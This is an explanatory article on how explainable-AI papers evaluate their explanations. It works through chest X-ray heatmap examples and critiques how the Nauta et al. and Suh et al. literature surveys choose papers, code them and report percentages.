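# How explainable AI papers evaluate their methods: what the literature surveys count and how far to trust the counts

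## What the surveys count, and in which categories

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that present a machine learning model's reasoning or behaviour in terms people can understand. Many researchers call the same thing "interpretability". A method paper introduces a new way of producing explanations and usually includes some evidence that the explanations are good. In a much smaller body of work, researchers survey that evidence by collecting papers, sometimes hundreds of them, and counting how many tested their explanations in each way.

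Hand-picked examples and computed scores are the most common forms of evaluation. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found that one in three method papers offered only examples, and one in five included a test with users. Tests in which the intended users do their real work are even less common, and Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe them as rare in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

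### One heatmap, four tests

A model that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, might output only a probability for each X-ray. An explanation method adds a heatmap (or saliency map), a coloured layer that is brightest over the areas that contributed most to that probability.

Grad-CAM, a widely used method of this kind, builds the heatmap from values inside the network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, describe the steps for a network whose last image layer is a ten-by-ten grid of cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers, roughly one for each visual pattern the network has learned to pick out. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the pneumothorax score depends on each pattern and weights the numbers accordingly. It then adds up the weighted numbers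 in each cell and discards negative totals. Software then stretches the grid over the X-ray.

*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) compares Grad-CAM, which draws on one layer of the network, with a method that draws on every layer. It is a convenient example because it contains three of the four tests that follow. The usual terms for such tests come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what task they do.

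The easiest test, which ranks below all three levels, is to print only a few heatmaps that look reasonable. This is called *anecdotal evidence*, and its weakness is that readers cannot know how many other heatmaps looked wrong. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, has a typical figure of this sort, with one "representative" heatmap for each of nine categories. Inspecting heatmaps can still reveal problems, as when Wollek and colleagues noticed that some of theirs highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax.

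A *functionally grounded* evaluation replaces people with a computed proxy for explanation quality. For heatmaps, a common proxy is the deletion metric, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE* along with a new heatmap method. The evaluator deletes the X-ray's pixels in order of their brightness in the heatmap, brightest first, and reruns the model after each step to record its probability for pneumothorax. The deletion score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels deleted. Lower is better, because the probability should drop sharply early on if the heatmap has found what the model relies on. For example, a straight-line fall from 0.9 to zero gives a score of 0.045 if it ends when a tenth of the image is gone, and 0.45 if it takes the whole image.

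Wollek and colleagues ran a version of this test that deletes small square patches. On one set of pneumothorax X-rays, the newer method scored 0.04 and Grad-CAM 0.12. That gap is clear, but a deletion score means little outside the set-up that produced it, partly because it depends on what fills the deleted areas. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value, while Wollek and colleagues pasted in patches from an image in which the model detected no pneumothorax. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), earlier researchers found that the ranking of six heatmap methods varied with the filling. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports that results are also sensitive to the size of the deleted pieces and to whether the tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or of the true one.

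In a *human-grounded* evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task. Wollek and colleagues did not run one, but a version for their heatmaps would show people without medical training an X-ray with its heatmap and ask whether the model reported a pneumothorax. The right answer is the model's output, even where the model was wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this task forward simulation. They recommend human-grounded tests for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure, and note that lay participants are cheaper and easier to find than experts.

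An *application-grounded* evaluation, or real-task evaluation, tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their own job. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that if the users are doctors diagnosing a disease, the best test is to have doctors perform diagnoses. They also accept tests in which experts do a shortened or partial version of the task. Wollek and colleagues gave 160 X-rays to three radiologists, who looked for a pneumothorax first with the model's prediction alone and then with a heatmap as well. The radiologists caught 64% of the cases before seeing the heatmap and 65% after. Their accuracy on X-rays without a pneumothorax stayed at 84%.

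Three readers taking a second look at the same images provide little evidence. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran a larger and better controlled comparison in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They had 113 radiologists search 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions and randomly assigned them to see either an AI score or the same score with a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, averaged 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

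Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, and possibly also when a method is immature or experiments on people would be unethical. The first condition is demanding. For the deletion metric, someone would have to show that heatmaps with better scores serve people better. The results of Wollek and colleagues offer only weak support for this. The newer method's deletion score was three times better than Grad-CAM's, but its heatmaps raised the radiologists' detection rate only from 61% to 64%, or three more correct readings out of 135. Grad-CAM's heatmaps brought no improvement.

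Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask that the evaluation match the claim. A team that claims to have optimised an accepted measure of interpretability can reasonably evaluate on that measure alone, but a team that claims to help radiologists needs to test with radiologists, or at least with people doing a closely related task. A paper that a survey counts as having no user study is therefore at fault only if its claims called for one.

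### Faithfulness and plausibility

The levels describe how a team ran its test. Tests also differ in what they measure, and two of the qualities they measure are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Some surveys, including the one by Nauta and colleagues, call faithfulness "correctness".

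The chest tube shows why this matters. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to drain the air, so tubes appear in many X-rays that carry the label "pneumothorax", and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. That gives four possible situations:

| | The heatmap is faithful | The heatmap is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the edge of the collapsed lung** | The lung edge lights up | Anything may light up, including the tube |
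| **The model relies on the tube** | The tube lights up | Anything may light up, including the lung edge |

A radiologist can't tell from the heatmap alone whether a highlighted tube comes from a bad model with a good explanation or a good model with a bad one. A highlighted lung edge can look reassuring even when both the model and the heatmap have failed. Nauta and colleagues cite work showing that heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image. Such a heatmap would look sensible on almost any X-ray, whatever the model was doing.

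A heatmap that looks wrong can be the most useful kind, because it may reveal a flaw in the model. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods to show that several COVID-19 detectors relied on confounding factors in the X-rays rather than signs of disease. The detectors had seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. That failure supports the interpretation that the models were bad and the explanations good, and inspecting the heatmaps alone could not have provided this evidence.

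A convincing heatmap can accompany a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, as a stand-in for plausibility, and tested whether correct findings had more concentrated maps than false alarms. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For their convolutional network, the result was 0.484 at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. Most false alarms came with maps as anatomically sensible as those of correct findings. The measure is crude, however, since a map can concentrate on the chest and still miss the lesion.

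Clinicians do not seem to detect this reliably. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and let them consult a model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in some cases. The biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions than radiologists without them, but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% compared with 57.7%).

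Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they exclude answers that people prepared in advance. This rules out some tests at the functionally grounded level, even though those tests need no participants. One example is the pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues also used. A heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside a box that a person drew around the object, so the test measures agreement with people. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A faithful heatmap would highlight the road and score a miss.

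Success on a real task does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because they would trust the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

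This leaves proxies such as deletion, which at least probe the model itself. But nobody can check them by observing the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. It describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

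### From papers to percentages

A systematic review is a literature survey that follows written rules, so that another team could in principle repeat it. The reviewers first set the databases or conferences, years and keywords for their search. They then apply an inclusion rule to decide which of the papers they find to keep. These papers form the corpus, whose size is the denominator of every percentage. The reviewers then code each paper, which means they read it and label it according to a coding scheme, a written set of categories with rules for applying them. Finally, they count the labels.

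*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a review of breast imaging, sorts 14 studies into four tiers of evaluation. Five studies offered only a qualitative impression that the explanations were plausible, seven measured explanation quality on their own data, and two tested it on outside data. None measured the effect on the people reading the mammograms.

A toy corpus shows how much the inclusion rules matter. Suppose a survey has five candidate papers, *RISE*, *PulmoX-Net* and the studies by Wollek et al., Senoner et al. and Jabbour et al., and reports the share that contain a user study, meaning any evaluation with human participants. If the survey admits only papers that introduce an explanation method, *RISE* alone remains, because the other four used existing heatmap methods. *RISE* has no human participants, so the share is 0%. If the survey admits every paper that presents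 explanations to a reader or user, all five remain and the share is 80%, because four had human participants. Clinicians made diagnoses in three of those four and rated heatmaps in *PulmoX-Net*.

Whether *PulmoX-Net* includes a user study depends on the definition. Clinicians reviewed 100 of its heatmaps, all from correctly classified X-rays, and gave them an average plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5, but they did not have to diagnose anything. The paper counts here because the definition includes any evaluation with human participants. A narrower definition that requires participants to perform a task with the explanation would exclude it and give a figure of 60% for the same five papers. Readers who see only the headline figure cannot tell which definition was used.

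Papers can also belong in several categories at once. Wollek and colleagues, for example, printed example heatmaps, computed scores and tested radiologists. If a reviewer records all three, the category shares can add up to more than 100%. The mammography review gave each of its 14 studies a single tier, so its counts add up to 14. When reviewers record every category that applies, the share of papers with any anecdotal evidence will be far larger than the share with only anecdotal evidence, and only the second share measures how many papers lack a systematic test.

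## A complete survey from search to result: 312 method papers, 2014 to 2020

Nauta and colleagues wrote down nearly every decision from their search to their percentages, so their survey is a good one to follow from start to finish. The nine researchers, from the University of Twente and the University of Duisburg-Essen, released it in January 2022, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2023.

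### From 606 titles to 312 papers

The search covered twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020. Five cover AI or machine learning in general (AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), one language processing (ACL), and four data mining, the web and information retrieval (KDD, ICDM, WWW and SIGIR). On 4 May 2021 the team searched DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, for papers from these conferences with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret" in the title. They got 606 results and narrowed them down in three steps.

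| Step | Papers removed | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Title search at twelve conferences | – | 606 |
| Drop companion papers, such as workshop papers | 112 | 494 |
| Keep original work that introduces, applies or evaluates an explanation method | 133 | 361 |
| Keep only papers that introduce a method | 49 | 312 |

The team searched only titles because words like "explain" appear in the abstracts of many papers unrelated to XAI. They accepted that they would miss some relevant papers, including those that speak of "transparency" or "intelligibility" and those whose titles name only a specific technique. The search missed *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the 2018 NeurIPS paper that compared heatmaps with edge detectors, because its title contains none of the search terms. Nauta and colleagues discuss the paper repeatedly and credit it with two of the evaluation methods in their catalogue,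 but it is missing from their lists of the papers that used those methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested existing methods, so it would not have reached the final 312 anyway, but a title search can also miss papers that introduce a method.

The choice of venues probably gives the survey a lower share of user studies than exists in XAI research as a whole. None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, a field in which user studies are routine. The team also searched no journals, which is where the experiments with clinicians by Wollek, Senoner, Jabbour and their colleagues all appeared.

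The 112 companion papers included extended abstracts, demonstrations, tutorials and doctoral consortium papers as well as workshop papers. Short formats leave little room for evaluation, so dropping them probably makes the remaining papers look somewhat more thorough.

Next, the reviewers dropped 133 papers that did not fit the inclusion rule. Some used "explain" or "interpret" in another sense, and others explained a dataset rather than a model. This step calls for judgement, so two reviewers checked 81 of the papers. They agreed on 68, or 84%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, so the team also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Theirs was 0.625, which they describe as substantial. The first reviewer had been unsure about most of the 81, so agreement across the whole set was probably higher.

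The last step removed 49 papers that apply or evaluate existing methods, because the team wanted to know how researchers test a method when they first present it. The results therefore cannot show whether anybody tested a method later. The number of such follow-up papers grew fast, from one in 2017 to three in 2018, 16 in 2019 and 29 in 2020.

The 312 remaining papers are more varied than the chest X-ray examples might suggest. Three quarters explain neural networks, 41% work with images and 31% with text. Only 21% produce heatmaps. Another 10% are about disentanglement, in which a network learns an internal code whose dimensions each stand for one recognisable thing, such as whether a face is smiling. Such a paper may have no obvious user to test, but it still counts in the denominator.

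### What the reviewers recorded

Reviewers worked alone but conferred often, and they read only the main text of each paper. The reviewer first checked whether the authors supported their explanations with only examples. If so, the reviewer marked the paper as exclusively anecdotal and stopped there. Otherwise, the reviewer listed every other evaluation in the paper and noted whether it was quantitative or qualitative, whether it involved users, and which quality of the explanation it measured. The reviewer also labelled each user study as human-grounded or application-grounded.

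*RISE*, the heatmap paper by Petsiuk and colleagues, is a simple example, although it appeared at a conference outside the twelve. It shows sample heatmaps but also reports deletion scores and pointing-game results, so a reviewer would not mark it as exclusively anecdotal. The reviewer would record both tests as quantitative evaluations without users. Deletion would count as a measure of correctness, the team's term for faithfulness. The pointing game would count as a measure of coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or believe and is close to plausibility.

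Correctness and coherence belong to a list of twelve qualities that the team calls the Co-12 properties, since every name begins with "co". The other ten are completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, covariate complexity, compactness, composition, confidence, context and controllability. Only three of these matter much for the results:

- **Compactness** is the size of the explanation.
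- **Covariate complexity** concerns whether the explanation is built from concepts that people can understand.
- **Completeness** is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. The form that reviewers recorded most often is *output-completeness*, or whether the explanation is sufficient to account for the model's output.

A heatmap that marks only one relevant pixel can be correct without being output-complete. Marking the whole image would make it output-complete, but probably wrong about the importance of most pixels.

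The reviewers did not count measurements of the model's accuracy, or of the running time of the model or the explanation method, as evaluation, because these don't show whether the explanations are good. They also excluded quantitative tests that use explanations to learn something about the model, such as whether it is biased. A paper with many accuracy figures and two sample heatmaps is therefore classed as exclusively anecdotal. So is a paper that evaluates its explanations only by showing examples and then uses the heatmaps to measure a model's reliance on shortcuts, even though DeGrave and colleagues showed how informative such work can be.

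The team makes an exception for a model that serves as its own explanation, such as a short decision tree, and accepts its predictive accuracy as evidence of output-completeness. About 13% of the 312 papers present such a transparent model, and some of them may count as quantitatively evaluated based on accuracy alone.

Skipping the appendices has the opposite effect. Conference papers have strict page limits, so authors sometimes move a small user study or an extra metric to the appendix, where these reviewers would not have seen it. Some papers in the anecdotal group may therefore contain more than anecdotal evidence.

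The agreement check on 81 papers covered only the decision to include a paper. The headline figures depend on the evaluation codes. The first author went over all the included papers a second time for these codes, but the team reports no agreement rate for them.

Outsiders can repeat only part of the work. The team put its 312 papers online in a searchable database, which Qazi, Bhutto and colleagues (2022) describe in *DMB Interactive Literature Website*. They list filters for the type of data, model, task, problem, explanation and method, along with the authors, year and venue, but none for how a paper's authors evaluated their explanations. The survey's tables help a little, since they cite the papers that used each quantitative test, but at least one of the lists is incomplete. Anyone who reuses the database also needs to limit it to the original entries, which the website marks, because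 the project's README, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Collection of Explainable AI Methods*, invites other researchers to add papers.

### A third of the papers had only examples

Nauta and colleagues report that 33% of the 312 papers relied on examples alone, 58% included quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. They add that 23% of the papers with user studies involved domain experts. The table gives all four figures as shares of the full 312.

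| What the paper contains | Share of all 312 papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 33% | about 103 |
| Quantitative evaluation | 58% | 181 |
| A user study | 22% | about 69 |
| A user study with domain experts | about 5% | about 16 |

The first three shares add up to 113% because a paper can have both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. Papers with only examples have neither, so the other two groups must fit within the remaining 67%. Their shares total 80%, so at least 13% of the papers, or about 41, have both kinds of evaluation.

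A single experiment can put a paper in both categories. If participants try to guess a model's output and the authors report how often the participants were right, the experiment is both a user study and a quantitative evaluation. So 58% is only an upper limit on the share of papers with computed metrics. The lower limit is 36%, which would be the share if every paper with a user study was counted as quantitative because of that study alone. The published totals don't narrow the range further.

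Some authors justified giving no numbers by arguing that their model was interpretable by design, or by offering a mathematical proof instead of a test. Nauta and colleagues are sceptical of the first justification. They cite Zachary Lipton's point that people may be unable to follow even a transparent model if it is large enough, and Jacovi and Goldberg's view that models presented as interpretable by design should meet the same standards as any other.

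Evaluation practices also varied widely between conferences. The share of method papers that relied on examples alone was 20% at CVPR and 55% at WWW, the highest of any conference. The share with a user study ranged from 6% at ICDM to 36% at WWW. The team noticed that about half of the papers at the more applied conferences relied on examples alone, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. They saw no clear pattern in the user studies. Some of the variation must be noise, since WWW contributed at most 11 papers and ICDM at most 18.

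Even so, these differences make it harder to accept the team's view that the twelve conferences are representative enough for the results to be extrapolated to the whole XAI literature. Different proportions of papers from the same twelve would have changed the totals, and adding human-computer interaction conferences could change them more.

### Experts took part in 5%, not 23%

The 23% applies only to the roughly 69 papers that had a user study, so it is easy to misquote. It amounts to about 16 papers, or about 5% of all 312.

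In *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, Naveed and colleagues (2024) list the four percentages one after another and state that "23% of the research was evaluated using domain experts". That would be about 72 papers, more than four times the actual number. It is also impossible, because every study with domain experts is a user study and only about 69 papers had any user study. The error matters more than usual because the review was written as a guide to evaluation with users.

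Their sentence also omits the word "exclusively" from the first figure, which turns 33% into the share of research with any anecdotal evidence, a share Nauta and colleagues did not report. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, correctly restate the figure as the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence.

The true share of papers that evaluated on a real task may be even lower than 5%. The protocol has no label for studies in which experts do a task that isn't their own, such as doctors only rating heatmaps. The team describes the 23% as papers that "evaluated with domain experts", so some of the 16 may have used experts without testing them on their real task.

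The catalogue of user studies gives some reason to suspect this. It covers all 361 papers, including those that apply or compare existing methods. The most common quantitative approach, used in 27 papers, was to ask participants to rate explanations for qualities such as usefulness or trust. Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, was used in 24. Nauta and colleagues name three other objective tests. In the first, people learn from explanations and then predict the right answer for new cases without the explanations. In the second, they pick out the example that does not belong with the rest. In the third, they look for a flaw that the researchers planted in the model. These tests can reveal a good deal about understanding, but none directly measures whether people do their own jobs better.

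### What the numbers measured

Of the 181 papers with quantitative evaluation, 73 measured one property, 56 measured two, 33 measured three, 16 measured four, and 3 measured five or six. The average was about two properties per paper.

The papers evaluated coherence and output-completeness most often, followed by correctness, compactness and covariate complexity. Papers that measured only one property often chose coherence. This weakens the contrast between anecdotal and quantitative evidence. An author who picks out a sensible-looking heatmap and one who computes how well a thousand heatmaps match boxes drawn by people are both checking whether the explanations look right. The computed score is much better evidence because it covers failures as well as successes, but it is still evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

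The catalogue of tests without users shows the same preference. Again across all 361 papers, it cites 62 that compared explanations with an expected answer based on domain knowledge, such as a box around the object or a text written by a person, and 31 that deleted or added features step by step. Only five used the parameter randomisation check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tests whether an explanation depends on the model. The evaluator scrambles the model's learned parameters and generates the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have reflected what the model had learned, but one that does change passes the check and may still be unfaithful.

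Output-completeness ranks high partly because of how Nauta and colleagues classified a measure called *fidelity*. If someone trains a small decision tree to imitate a neural network and offers the tree as an explanation, fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. Authors sometimes present it as proof that the explanation is faithful, but Nauta and colleagues code it as output-completeness because the tree could reach the same answers in a different way. A team that accepted the papers' own descriptions would count more papers in the same corpus as measuring correctness.

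Nauta and colleagues recommend covering as many of the twelve properties as possible, but accept that no method will do well on all of them. For example, an explanation that covers everything a model does is unlikely to be short. They would let authors prioritize properties according to the application, as long as the authors justify their choice. By that standard, a paper that measures only one property can be adequate if its authors explain why they chose it.

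### The trend from 2016 to 2020

The survey's yearly chart starts in 2016, because the corpus has only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015. From 2016 to 2020, the share of papers that offered only examples as evidence fell, and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed around 20%. Nauta and colleagues conclude that evaluation practice in the field is maturing.

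That is a fair description of the metrics but less so of the user studies. The number of user studies grew with the number of XAI papers, but their share stayed constant. The decline in papers with only examples must therefore have come mostly from more evaluation without users.

Nauta and colleagues also compare their 58% with figures from two earlier reviews. Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 that presented an explanation technique or tool, and found that 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Adadi and Berrada found in 2018 that only 5% of the papers they analysed had evaluated an interpretable method and quantified its relevance. Nauta and colleagues take the difference as a sign that evaluation has become more extensive, though they concede that their choice of conferences may have contributed. The 67% of papers that went beyond examples is a better match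 for Nunes and Jannach's 21%, and using it widens the gap. I still wouldn't take the gap as strong evidence of progress, because the reviews covered different papers and counted different things, and twelve highly selective conferences are likely to publish more thorough work than the literature at large.

The yearly chart is better evidence of change because the search terms, conferences and coding rules stayed the same throughout, but the mix of papers shifted. NeurIPS, the largest contributor to the corpus, had especially big increases in 2018 and 2020, and only 25% of its method papers relied on examples alone, compared with 33% overall. Its growth could explain part of the decline in anecdotal papers even if individual authors didn't change how they worked.

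## Choosing the papers: how the search sets the percentage

Nauta and colleagues found a user study in 22% of the method papers they reviewed. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Suh and colleagues, puts the share for XAI papers in general at 0.7%, about thirty times lower. The two teams covered different literature and also looked for user studies in different ways. Nauta and colleagues used keywords in titles to find XAI papers and then read the ones they kept. Suh and colleagues used keywords a second time, to pick out papers that might have involved people, and read only those.

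### 18,254 papers found, 253 read

The study's four authors work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and one is a research librarian. They presented it in 2025 at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference, as "late-breaking work", a short format for early results. Over three months they refined two searches of Scopus, a large database of abstracts and citations. The broad search for XAI papers returned 18,254. The narrow search added terms for human testing and returned 253.

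Three people with a background in XAI scored each of the 253 papers. A paper got a 1 if its authors had tested the XAI method in an experiment with people, and a 0 otherwise. The scorers settled disagreements together, and the team reports no agreement rate. They excluded 16 papers as off topic, such as philosophical arguments and reviews of the field. Of the other 237, they gave 128 a 1 and 109 a 0.

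| Set of papers | Papers | The 128 as a share of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the XAI terms | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Also matched the terms for human testing | 253 | 51% |
| On topic | 237 | 54% |

The scorers gave a 0 to papers that called their model explainable by design, and to papers that only compared explanations with existing human labels. They were more lenient about the quality of the human tests. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three domain experts. Many recruited students, and many asked little more than whether an explanation seemed explainable. The number of real-task evaluations must be well below 128.

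Suh and colleagues wanted to know how many of the papers that claim to make AI explainable to humans back the claim with evidence. Neither 0.7% nor 54% measures that. Nobody screened the 18,254 papers, so many of them may make no such claim. The 253 papers were selected because their titles or abstracts contain phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team labels this group "claims about humans" and concludes that nearly half of the papers that directly claim human explainability never test it. But the search would miss a paper that claims in its abstract that any doctor will understand its explanations, if the abstract contained none of the search phrases. The 54% therefore mostly measures how well the narrow search worked.

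The paper also misdescribes its denominators in the text. It states that of every 1,000 XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight provide empirical validation. The team did not read any of those papers, and all 128 papers it counted as providing validation come from the group that does mention humans. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article on the study goes further and describes a group that the study does not contain, "approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans at all", with fewer than a dozen validated.

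### What the search string matches

Librarians judge a search by its *precision*, the share of retrieved papers that are relevant, and its *recall*, or sensitivity, the share of relevant papers that it retrieves. The narrow search had a precision of 51% (128 of 253). This added reading time but did not distort the count, because the readers discarded the irrelevant papers. Low recall would make the 0.7% too low, because any paper with a user study that the search missed was counted as a paper without one. Suh and colleagues report no test of recall.

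They did print both search strings in full, so anyone can check what the searches would find. The narrow string requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed closely by one of seven terms: "experiment\*", "test", "trial", "evaluat\*", "validat\*", "feedback" or "interview". The asterisk stands for any ending. "Study" and "participants" are not on the list, although "user study" is the usual name for what the team wanted to find.

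The operator PRE/1 joins the two halves. According to Scopus' *Quick Reference Guide* (2022), PRE/n allows up to n words between two terms and keeps them in the order given. Kraus and Premji (2025), in *Tip #59*, a guide to such operators, confirm that PRE/0 finds adjacent words, so PRE/1 allows up to one word in between. Scopus' help page *Search Tips* adds that terms inside the operator also match their plurals and spelling variants, and that the search engine ignores hyphens. These rules give the following results for phrases that an abstract might contain.

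| Phrase in the title or abstract | Match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "user evaluation" | Yes | The words are adjacent |
| "user-centred evaluation" | Yes | One word in between |
| "trained with human feedback" | Yes | The words match, though they describe training |
| "a user study with 40 participants" | No | Neither "study" nor "participants" is listed |
| "we evaluated it with users" | No | The order is reversed |
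| "twelve radiologists tested the system" | No | Neither "user" nor "human" appears |
| "end-user testing" | Probably not | "test" has no asterisk |

The last row is based on an example in *Search Tips*, where a search for "contrast" also finds "contrasts" but needs an asterisk to find "contrasting". If "test" behaves the same way, the string misses "Human end-user testing", the team's own label for this part in their table of search terms.

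Experiments with professionals are especially easy to miss, because authors tend to call the participants by their profession. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses of skin lesions and tested it with 116 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the system's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. The explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not produce a statistically significant increase in accuracy. Surveys rarely find papers like this one, which test a new method on its intended users' diagnostic task. The broad search would find it because its abstract contains "explainable artificial intelligence". The narrow search would miss it because the abstract calls the experiment a "reader study" and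 the participants "clinicians", so Suh and colleagues' method would count it as a paper without human evaluation.

Other papers match by luck. In their preprint abstract, Senoner and colleagues describe experiments with factory workers and radiologists, but nothing in that description fits the string. The abstract matches only because they write earlier that opaque models make it difficult "for humans to validate a prediction". *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) reports interviews with 39 people, described in the abstract as a "user study" and a "user-centered assessment". Neither phrase matches, but the title does, because "centric" fits in the one-word gap.

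Both searches cover only titles and abstracts, so they miss any user study that appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. This probably affects method papers most, since a small user study is seldom their main result. The searches also leave out the keywords authors give their papers. Scopus has a separate field code that includes these keywords, and UniSA Library's *Systematic reviews*, a handout for researchers, recommends it.

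Unless an abstract contains "XAI", the broad string requires "explainab\*", "interpretab\*", "understandab\*" or "transparen\*" within one word of "AI" or "machine learning", spelled out or abbreviated. An abstract about "interpretable neural networks" or "explanations for image classifiers" would not qualify on those words alone, but a policy paper on "transparent AI" would qualify even if it didn't discuss explanation methods. The 18,254 papers therefore leave out some of the XAI literature and include some papers that don't belong to it.

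### How many user studies the search could have missed

Other surveys suggest that the number is large. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers from that field alone, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) found 121 user studies in 100 articles. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. These collections overlap, and some of their papers may fall outside the 18,254, so we can't calculate a corrected rate directly from them. But 128 is probably not close to the full number.

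Suh and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that even if their search had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of the papers would have tested with humans. That is a good defence of their broad conclusion that most XAI papers contain no human evaluation, but not of the figure in the title. The study also doesn't show that the undercount could be no more than tenfold. A tenfold undercount would require user studies in just 6.4% of the papers that nobody read.

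The search matched 253 of the 18,254 papers, leaving 18,001. If 5% of those contained a user study, the search missed about 900. Adding the 128 it found gives about 1,028 papers with user studies, which corrects the share to 5.6% of the total. The search would have found only about one in eight of these papers.

| Assumed share of the 18,001 with a user study | Missed papers | Corrected rate | Recall of the search |
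|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 180 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 5% | 900 | 5.6% | 12% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 10.6% | 7% |

To find out which row is right, a team could draw 300 of the 18,001 unmatched papers at random, read them in full and score them by the same rules. If 1% of the unmatched papers had a user study, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 5% (0.99^300). Finding none would therefore put the missed share below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 15 of the 300 had a user study, the estimate would be 5%, with a range of roughly 3% to 8%, and the corrected rate for all 18,254 papers would be between about 4% and 9%.

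Finding no missed papers in a random sample of 300 unmatched ones would not quite be enough to support the title's claim that the overall rate is below 1%. For that claim to hold, the search can have missed at most 54 papers, or 0.3% of the unmatched ones. Showing this would take a random sample of about 1,000 with no missed papers. A much smaller sample could refute it. If the missed share were 0.3%, a sample of 300 would contain four or more missed papers only about once in 70 tries.

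Two people reading 300 papers would need 600 readings, fewer than the 759 it took for three people to each score the 253 matched papers. The same readers could also note which papers are off topic. Suh and colleagues assumed that the full set has the same share of off-topic papers as the 253, about 6%, which leaves the rate at 0.7%. But papers that mention user evaluations are probably more likely than the rest to be about an explanation method. If half of the 18,254 papers were off topic, the same 128 papers would be 1.4% of the rest.

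A quicker check, which UniSA Library recommends for any systematic search, is to collect a test set of papers already known to be relevant and count how many the search retrieves. For this study, the 97 core papers in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, would be a good start. That survey's search terms include "user study" and "participant", so the test set would favour papers that use those words. The test set would expose gaps in the search string but would estimate recall less reliably than a random sample.

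### Designing the search for a new survey

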